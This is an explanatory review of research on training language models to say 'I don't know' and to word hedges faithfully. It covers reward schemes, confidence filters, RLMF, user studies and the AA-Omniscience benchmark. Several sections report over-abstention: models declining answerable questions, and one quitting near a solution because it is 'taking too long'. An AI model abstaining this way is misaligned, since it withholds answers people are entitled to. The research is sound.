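A developer can also fix the penalty for errors and vary the reward for declining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA questions. They gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than declining earns when p is above (1 + r)/2.

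| Reward r for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At r = −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so declining never earns a higher expected reward than answering, and neither model declined. At r = 0, Granite suddenly declined most questions. Its accuracy before training was 47%, just below the threshold, while Qwen's was 68%. A reward that makes one model usefully cautious can make another decline most questions.

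The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. But the jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance, and it makes "moderate" settings hard to find for a weak model.

On open-ended math problems, the method failed in the opposite direction. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no examples of it to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the model on examples of abstention. In one version they replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". In another they followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The random version worked better, getting 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 21% and 34% for the R-Tuning version. They suspect that the R-Tuning version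 contained too many "I don't know" answers, about 60%, for the model to recover from.

### Over-abstention and the model that declines everything

The main drawback of all these methods is over-abstention, or declining questions the model could have answered. Mohamadi and colleagues measured it by giving the declined math problems to the λ = 0 model. Of the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model usually declined, the λ = 0 model got 34% right, so most of those abstentions were sensible. The λ = 10 model usually declined 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model got 75% of them right.

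Per 1,000 math problems, training with λ = 1 removed 52 wrong answers and 9 right ones. Training with λ = 10 removed 87 wrong answers and 256 right ones. Losing that many right answers can make sense for drug doses, but in a shop it would leave hundreds of customers waiting for a human to answer questions the assistant could have answered. In some puzzles, the λ = 10 model reasoned correctly almost to the solution and then abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions and found that 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long."

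*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls such abstentions "lost value". It tests a method that needs no training and has the model question its own answer first. On average across 11 models, one version led the model to decline 12.3% of questions and lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.2 percentage points. If the answers the model still gave were unchanged, about two thirds of the withheld answers were right.

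At the extreme, a model declines every question and so scores 0 at any penalty. For the λ = 10 medical model, this was close to the best available policy, since none of the medical models in the experiment reached 91% accuracy even on the questions they answered. For the λ = 20 puzzle model, a much better policy existed, but training did not produce it. The λ = 10 puzzle model earned 0.56 points per puzzle when each error was penalized 20 points.

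The group comparison helps explain the failure. Early in training, a model with a high λ loses many points, and the quickest way to stop losing them is to say "I don't know" to everything. Once all the responses to a question are "I don't know", they all earn 0, so none is rewarded over the others. Developers often add a second penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the pull from this penalty can vanish too. The λ = 10 puzzle model seems to have come close to getting stuck this way. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only about 10% by step 300.

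One remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50% however hard the training questions are. It derives an abstention reward that runs from 1, when all the model's attempts at the question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. Declining a question the model can reliably answer then earns the same −1 as a wrong answer.

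### Abstain-R1: saying what is missing

If a customer asks "Can I still return these?" without giving the purchase date, nobody can answer. "I don't know" is correct but unhelpful, and it is better to ask for the date. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to handle such cases. In one example, a math problem defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y.

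They started from Qwen2.5-3B and first trained it on 4,600 worked examples. Reinforcement learning followed, on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions, with this reward:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" alone | "I don't know" plus the correct missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | – | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

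A second small model judges whether the explanation matches a reference. Suppose the model being trained is certain of its answer if the question is answerable. Declining with the correct explanation then has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance that information is missing exceeds 67%. Without the explanation, the threshold is 87%. The reward therefore discourages an unexplained "I don't know" much more than one with the correct explanation.

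On the researchers' own test, Abstain-R1 declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly named the missing information for 55%, up from 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52% and correctly named the missing information for 47%. Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%.

But it also declined 20% of the answerable questions, slightly more than before training (19%) and more than twice DeepSeek-R1's 8.5%. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, so that nothing offset the reward for abstaining, that share rose to 36% and accuracy fell to 46%.

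Prompting alone provided some of the benefit. Five examples in the prompt raised the untrained 3B model's rate of declining unanswerable questions to 59%. With the same kind of prompt, a 32B model declined about as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 (66%), named the missing information more often (60%), and declined fewer answerable questions (15%).

Abstain-R1 solves a different problem from Reinforced Hesitation. On an answerable question, it rewards a wrong answer more than "I don't know", so it trains the model to notice gaps in the question rather than in its own knowledge. A support assistant needs to notice both kinds.

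### Does abstention have to be trained in?

Mohamadi and colleagues found in their prompt test that instructions don't work well, and concluded that effective abstention requires a change in training. But a deployer could instead let the model answer everything and have separate software withhold the doubtful answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They first trained each model for accuracy alone, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A separate component then estimated confidence in each answer and withheld those below a threshold.

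They compared this approach with three methods that train a model to abstain: R-Tuning; TruthRL, which uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1, making it equivalent to Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1; and UCPO, which adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. A model can get fewer answers wrong just by answering fewer questions, so for each comparison they set the external threshold to answer the same share of questions as the other method. The table shows average error rates among the answers given, across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The confidence estimate comes from a probe of the model's internal activity.

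| Rival method | Rival's error rate | External filter, original model | External filter, accuracy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat the filter on the original model but not on the accuracy-trained one. Zhang and colleagues traced its advantage to more accurate answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also produce. TruthRL was no better at choosing what to withhold. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for a filter that sampled ten more answers and measured their agreement in meaning.

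This is good evidence against the claim that abstention must be trained into the model, but it doesn't show that filtering is always better. TruthRL and the filter were nearly tied on two of the three models, and most of the filter's advantage came from the third, Qwen3-8B. The TruthRL rewards implied thresholds of at most 75%, while Reinforced Hesitation had its largest advantage over RLCR at 91%. RLCR uses the confidence that the model states, which is a weaker signal than a probe. Nobody seems to have compared Reinforced Hesitation with a good probe at very high penalties.

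*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) also found clearer gains from a filter than from reinforcement learning. The filter was a separate "selector" trained to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right. On trivia questions, it raised coverage from 20% to 31% compared with the model's own adjusted self-assessment, and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The paper's changes to reinforcement learning helped in some training runs and hurt in others. On a second set of questions, even the selector scored slightly below a policy of always declining.

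Moon found a similar weakness in a filter that was adjusted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another about less familiar subjects. The filter answered too many questions and, at a 75% threshold, scored lower than it would have by declining every question. An external filter still has to learn from examples that resemble the questions customers ask.

### Who sets the threshold, and when

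With Reinforced Hesitation, the developer sets the threshold through λ during training, and the deployer gets a model with that level of caution built in. A deployer that can train the model itself could choose its own λ, but each change would require another training run. Retraining may not give fine control either. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings coverage varied by less than five points.

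A single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt would solve this. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one on math problems, varying λ at random between 0 and 10. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 points across that range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better, which suggests that the adjustable model had mostly not learned to use the stated penalty.

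The results were even stranger when Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two stated thresholds, 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a laxer threshold of 30%. At a 75% threshold it answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Many deployers add an instruction like that and expect it to affect only length.

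An external filter lets the deployer set a higher threshold for questions about refunds than for questions about opening hours, and change either later. But the deployer first has to adjust the filter on enough labeled questions. In Moon's experiment, at a 75% threshold, a filter adjusted on 100 labeled questions scored worse than declining every question, while one adjusted on 200 scored better. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. Comparing several sampled answers doesn't require that access, but the deployer has to pay for every answer.

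A deployer can add a filter to a model trained to abstain, but the filter can only withhold more answers. To get answers to the questions the model declined, the deployer has to pass them to a model that abstains less. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on math by passing each declined problem from the λ = 10 model to the λ = 5, 2 and 1 models in turn. The chain got 88.5% right, declined 4.6% and got 6.9% wrong, which is hardly different from using the λ = 1 model alone. A deployer that expects its threshold to change is probably better off with a model that attempts every question and an adjustable filter.

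## RLMF: making hedged wording match the model's confidence

If an assistant attempts every question, its deployer still has to decide how it should word doubtful answers. A customer who reads "I think you can return it, but please check" will probably act differently from one who reads "You can return it". The difference in wording is useful only if it reflects a real difference between the answers.

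Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues call this *factual calibration* in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). They distinguish it from *faithful calibration*, in which the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence.

An assistant's wording can be faithful to the model's confidence without being factually calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an assistant has learned that kettles come with a two-year guarantee. Customers ask about 100 different kettles, and it answers "definitely two years" every time, however often they repeat the question. The wording is faithful because the model's answer never varies, but its factual calibration is poor because only 60 of the kettles have that guarantee. A second assistant answers 100 mixed questions,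 adds "I'm about 60% sure" to each answer, and gets 60 right, so its factual calibration is perfect. But if it would repeat half of its answers every time and change the other half at each attempt, using the same wording for both hides a difference that customers could use.

Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) mainly addresses the second assistant's fault. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. Liu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research developed the method and presented it in 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models.

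### Measuring internal confidence

Liu and colleagues estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence of its answer by having it answer the same question 20 more times. A second model compares each new answer with the sentence, scoring a contradiction as 1, an unclear case as 0.5 and agreement as 0. Internal confidence is 1 minus the average score. If 12 answers agree with the sentence, 4 contradict it and 4 are unclear, the internal confidence is 1 − (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/20 = 0.7.

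Another language model then rates how decisive the sentence sounds, from 0 to 1. If the sentence contains "definitely" and gets a 1, the gap is 0.3 and the faithfulness is 0.7. The overall score averages faithfulness evenly across the model's range of internal confidence, so a model can't score well just by sounding sure on easy questions. A perfect score is 1, and a model whose wording is unrelated to its internal confidence scores about 0.5.

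### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

The model first learns from 1,800 examples to state its confidence in each sentence as a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then compares 32 responses to the same question, as in RLCR, but the main reward depends on the model's internal confidence rather than on whether the answer was right. The reward for each sentence is 1 − (c − g)², where c is the stated confidence and g is the internal confidence. This reward has a weight of 12, while correctness and factual calibration each have a weight of 1. The remaining rewards concern the format.

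RLMF adds a self-judgment to this:

1. After each response, the model predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated numbers match its internal confidence.
2. Software calculates the share of sentences in which the two really were within 0.10 of each other.
3. The quality of the self-judgment is Z = 1 − (predicted − actual)².
4. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + Z.

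Suppose two responses are both 0.6 points above the average, and all their numbers match. The model predicted 0.9 for the first, so Z is 0.99 and the advantage grows to 0.6 × 1.99 = 1.19. It predicted 0.2 for the second, so Z is 0.36 and the advantage grows only to 0.6 × 1.36 = 0.82. Training therefore reinforces the first response more strongly.

Responses with below-average faithfulness get no bonus for accurate self-judgment. Otherwise, a model could earn the bonus by stating bad numbers and correctly predicting that they were bad. When the researchers replaced the faithfulness reward with a reward for self-judgment, Llama 3.1's faithfulness score was only 0.71 and its accuracy fell to 21%.

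The model's judgment of its own answers also determines which questions it is trained on. The model answers questions from PopQA, a set of trivia questions, many about obscure subjects, and hedges where it is unsure. It then rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its internal confidence. Liu and colleagues train it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. In a test with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on only the high-rated questions left Llama overconfident where its internal confidence was low, while training on only the low-rated ones left it underconfident where its internal confidence was high.

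### From numbers to phrases

The trained model still states its confidence in numbers, so a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites each response to express that confidence in words. Liu and colleagues chose the words from two collections in which people rated how confident phrases sound. One comes from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for which a language model wrote 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal, and people annotated them.

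Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of each phrase and sorted the phrases into bins 0.05 wide. For each sentence, the rewriting model gets 20 random phrases from the bin that matches the sentence's confidence score. It must choose a suitable phrase and leave the facts unchanged. A deployer can therefore ask for a chatty or formal tone without retraining the first model.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

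Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They tested them on up to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets:

- factual questions (PopQA and SimpleQA)
- a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions (SelfAware)
- spotting hallucinations (HaluEval)
- exam questions (MMLU)
- science (SciQ and ARC-Challenge)
- math (MATH and UMWP)
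- language understanding (SuperGLUE)

The table shows averages over all ten for the two larger models. "Prompting" means instructing the model to hedge precisely, and "example training" means training it on answers that contain suitable hedges.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
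| Prompting | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Example training | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (numbers) | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF (numbers) | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF (rewritten in words) | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The rewriting loses almost nothing, and RLMF's wording is much more faithful than that produced by prompting or example training. The trained models are also more accurate than the originals, but not because of RLMF, since standard reinforcement learning achieved about the same accuracy. The trained Llama still gets 59% of questions wrong. With prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 69%, though they scored only 0.70 and 0.61 for faithfulness. (Newer models have since replaced both.) Most customers would be better off with the more accurate model, even if its hedges are less faithful.

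A model's wording can also match its confidence while its factual calibration is worse. Llama's internal confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.26 after RLMF, compared with 0.20 after standard reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the score was better after RLMF, at 0.19 compared with 0.26.

Liu and colleagues emphasize that RLMF generalizes to all ten tasks after training on PopQA alone, but the preliminary stage had already used 200 questions from each task, with the model's internal confidence attached to every sentence. Without that stage, Qwen3-8B's average falls from 0.83 to about 0.69, though Llama's falls only slightly. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Multiplying by 2 + Z instead of 1 + Z lowered Llama's faithfulness to 0.76 and its accuracy to 22%.

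### What "up to 63%" compares

The abstract states that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning "by up to 63%". This matches the faithfulness scores of Qwen3-8B, since 0.83 is 63% higher than 0.51. The same calculation for Llama gives 9%. Neither percentage measures a reduction in false answers.

The 63% also depends on a weak baseline. Standard reinforcement learning left Qwen3-8B slightly less faithful than the original model, and the researchers mention that this kind of training often produced gibberish. Both versions used the same training questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the self-judgment bonus, but those questions suited standard reinforcement learning badly. When Liu and colleagues instead selected questions by averaging the model's self-ratings over 20 answers, standard reinforcement learning's score rose to 0.62, which would reduce RLMF's lead to 34%.

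### How people read hedges

Three graduate students compared 120 responses from RLMF with responses from example training, and judged RLMF's wording more natural 98% of the time. The comparison tested style, not whether readers correctly understood how reliable an answer was.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They used 301 American participants and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Each participant read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured a "calibration gap", which their university, UC Irvine (2025), describes as a disconnect between what models know and what people think they know.

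With the models' default explanations, people were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations didn't convey much of the useful information in those probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the phrase expressed more certainty. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is indirect evidence for methods like RLMF, because nobody in the experiment used an assistant that consistently matched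 its wording to its confidence.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions, however. A customer can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

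In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective. These results may differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues partly because participants could look for information elsewhere, which makes doubt more useful.

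Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Few writers would expect a 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". Part of it may be chance, since the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. "I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt the study collected from chat models. If a model uses it for mild doubt, people will discard many right answers.

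### A number, a phrase or nothing

The largest recent experiment found much weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, math or medicine. Some also saw a label ("high" or "low" confidence), a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Others saw only the answer. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. On average, people rated even answers with a clear warning as more accurate than not. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected their trust.

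This seems to favor showing no signal, especially since the answers with signals often scored no differently from those without. But the participants had no decision to make and saw only one answer each, so they had little reason to pay attention to the signal. Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer questions, and expressed doubt made a difference to them. Their situation was closer to that of a customer about to book a flight.

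Numbers are precise, and a deployer can check them against results. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment, percentages led to the lowest initial trust. Low trust isn't necessarily a fault, because the average includes wrong answers and answers marked 30%, which people ought to trust less.

A more serious problem is that readers disagree about what the number means. Some interviewees took 85% as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A company that shows percentages therefore needs to explain them, for example with "about 85 of 100 answers like this one are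 right", and make sure the explanation is true.

More detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model. Half of the answers were wrong. Highlighting the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step of the reasoning made them check less elsewhere, perhaps because the scores already felt like a check. A single score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the three reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in the results.

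Phrases fit well into a conversation, and there is better evidence that they change what people do. But RLMF's table of phrases uses average ratings. If half of readers take "probably" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 90%, a model that uses it for 75% will mislead both groups.

Customers may also stop noticing hedges that appear in every answer. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers even though all the major chatbots carry warnings. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of hedged answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. RLMF doesn't prevent this, because a model that is unsure about most questions will faithfully hedge most of its answers, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalize repetition.

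Warren and colleagues suggest erring on the side of low confidence because, when people in the experiment learned the truth, they lost more trust after a high-confidence signal (0.57 points on average) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). But if a deployer follows this advice for every question, the AI will hedge more often, and customers will have more reason to ignore the hedges.

A deployer can combine the options by keeping the confidence number internal and showing a phrase only when the number falls below a threshold. The phrase should state which part of the answer is doubtful and what to do about it, like the specific warning that might have helped Moffatt. At still lower confidence, the assistant can hand off the question, since an airline's customers usually have someone to ask, unlike the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

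## AA-Omniscience: a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can choose one that guesses less. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a benchmark for making that comparison. Its scoring follows the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise errors. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and scores zero for declining to answer.

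### Questions chosen to be hard

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write, revise and filter the questions automatically, starting from official documentation and other authoritative publications.

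Each question had to have a single short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. GPT-5 made ambiguous questions more specific or removed them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation was removed because it tested memory of one page rather than knowledge of the subject. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult, so low scores partly reflect the design. They acknowledge that the wording may favour GPT-5 and related models, and that the questions are all in English and draw heavily on English-speaking countries.

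The models get no documents or search tool. Their instructions tell them to reply with the answer alone, and to say so if they don't know the answer or if they need more information, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions don't state how large the penalty for a wrong answer is, although Kalai and colleagues recommend stating it.

### Four grades and three formulas

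Another language model compares each reply with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

The boundaries between grades are sometimes odd. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is software version "1.5.0", so it would count as a hallucination. But if a model replies that it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment and names two philosophers who might have, the answer counts as not attempted, even though one of the names is right.

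If c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, then

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. Accuracy and the index cover all the questions, but the hallucination rate covers only those the model did not get right. A rate of 88% means that the model gave wrong answers to 88% of those questions, not that 88% of all its answers were false. The share of all questions that a model got wrong is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get right.

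A program that declined everything would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest a future version could deduct only half a point for an error. That would lower the break-even confidence from 50% to 33%, which is far too low for questions about refunds or drug doses.

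### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.1 led the original ranking with an index of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives an index of about 13, allowing for rounding. Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right and had a hallucination rate of 58%, so it got about 33% wrong (0.58 × 57%) and its index is about 10.

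The table adds three models from the paper. The last three columns can be calculated from the first two, and "answers given" leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% | 43% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 43% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
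| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

The hallucination rate is a useful measure of how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, but customers can't use it to judge how far to trust the answers they receive. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have very different hallucination rates, yet 43% of the answers each gave were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of the five models, but more than half of its answers were wrong because it lacked the knowledge to get even the few questions it attempted mostly right.

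Gemini's lead over Opus 4.5 also depends on the size of the penalty. Gemini gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions and 7 more wrong ones, so it leads as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 points. With a penalty of 3 points, Gemini would score −67 and Opus −56.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model differed by domain. Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A clinic and a law firm would have had reason to choose different models, but the overall ranking would not have shown this. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions so that others could run the test, but these are too few to give reliable results for a single domain.

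### A new version in October 2026

Scores rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a spring 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page with an index of 33, and Artificial Analysis later reported 44 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's improvement came mostly from less guessing. At the highest setting for effort (how much a model reasons before it answers), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Accuracy also rose by four points, so the newer model's caution did not reduce its correct answers overall.

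In October, the firm replaced the test with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The grader has changed too, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and then to GPT-5.6 Luna. Even within the first version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 54% to 56% and its index from 13 to 16, according to an early 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis's results page. The first change of grader may explain this. So differences of two or three points between results from different months mean little.

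### The autumn 2026 results

GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's rate can't be compared directly with its predecessor's 51%, because the two figures come from different versions of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort, in results that accompanied Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's models had far lower rates on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

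The same leaderboard lists the index, now called the net score, for its top three models, and an accuracy of 68% for Claude Fable 5.1. The formulas give the remaining figures for these three models to within about a point, or about four points for Fable's rate.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
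| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

For the other models, the published figures only give limits on how often they are right or wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. It is therefore probably right on at least 66% of questions, which is Opus 5.5's best accuracy at any effort setting, and wrong on at most 20%. Gemini 4 Argon does not have one of the top three net scores, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. It has the lowest hallucination rate of the listed models, but it doesn't answer about half of the questions correctly.

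Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than the two Claude models but has the highest net score because it makes so few errors. How much this matters depends on how harmful an error would be. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, all three models would practically tie, scoring between 56 and 57. With a 9-point penalty, which corresponds to answering only when confidence is above 90%, Carbon would score about 18, Opus 5.5 about −91 and Fable 5.1 about −130. For a question like a drug dose, only Carbon would be worth using without a search tool.

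Kalai and colleagues feared that developers would ignore a separate hallucination test. But since January 2026, AA-Omniscience has been part of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking that combines several benchmarks. Accuracy now makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% is the share of missed questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer (100% minus the hallucination rate). A developer can therefore climb the ranking by training a model to guess less. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon's strong result at its September launch came partly from fewer hallucinations.

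### What the hallucination rate leaves out

A model's hallucination rate can rise without any new false answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is the 25 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to the 25 questions it declined, it gets 75 right and 25 wrong, and its rate rises to 25/25, or 100%. The new model is better for customers, and its net score doubles from 25 to 50. But its contribution to the Intelligence Index stays the same, because the 2.5 points it gains for accuracy cancel the 2.5 points it loses for the higher hallucination rate.

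For the same reason, two models' rates describe different sets of questions. Opus 5.5's rate covers the roughly 35% of questions it did not answer correctly, and Carbon's covers roughly 41%. The questions a more knowledgeable model misses are probably more obscure, and the published rates don't show whether that makes a model more or less likely to guess. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models missed. A model can also get a low rate by knowing little and often declining to answer. The lowest rate on a late leaderboard for the first version was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few companies would want answering their customers.

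The rate also doesn't measure how often a model misleads people in ordinary use. Measuring that would require a sample of real conversations. Most customers don't ask questions as specialised as the heating value of coal coke. A model that guesses on 59% of the expert questions it can't answer may still be right about nearly everything customers ask, if it rarely lacks the answer.

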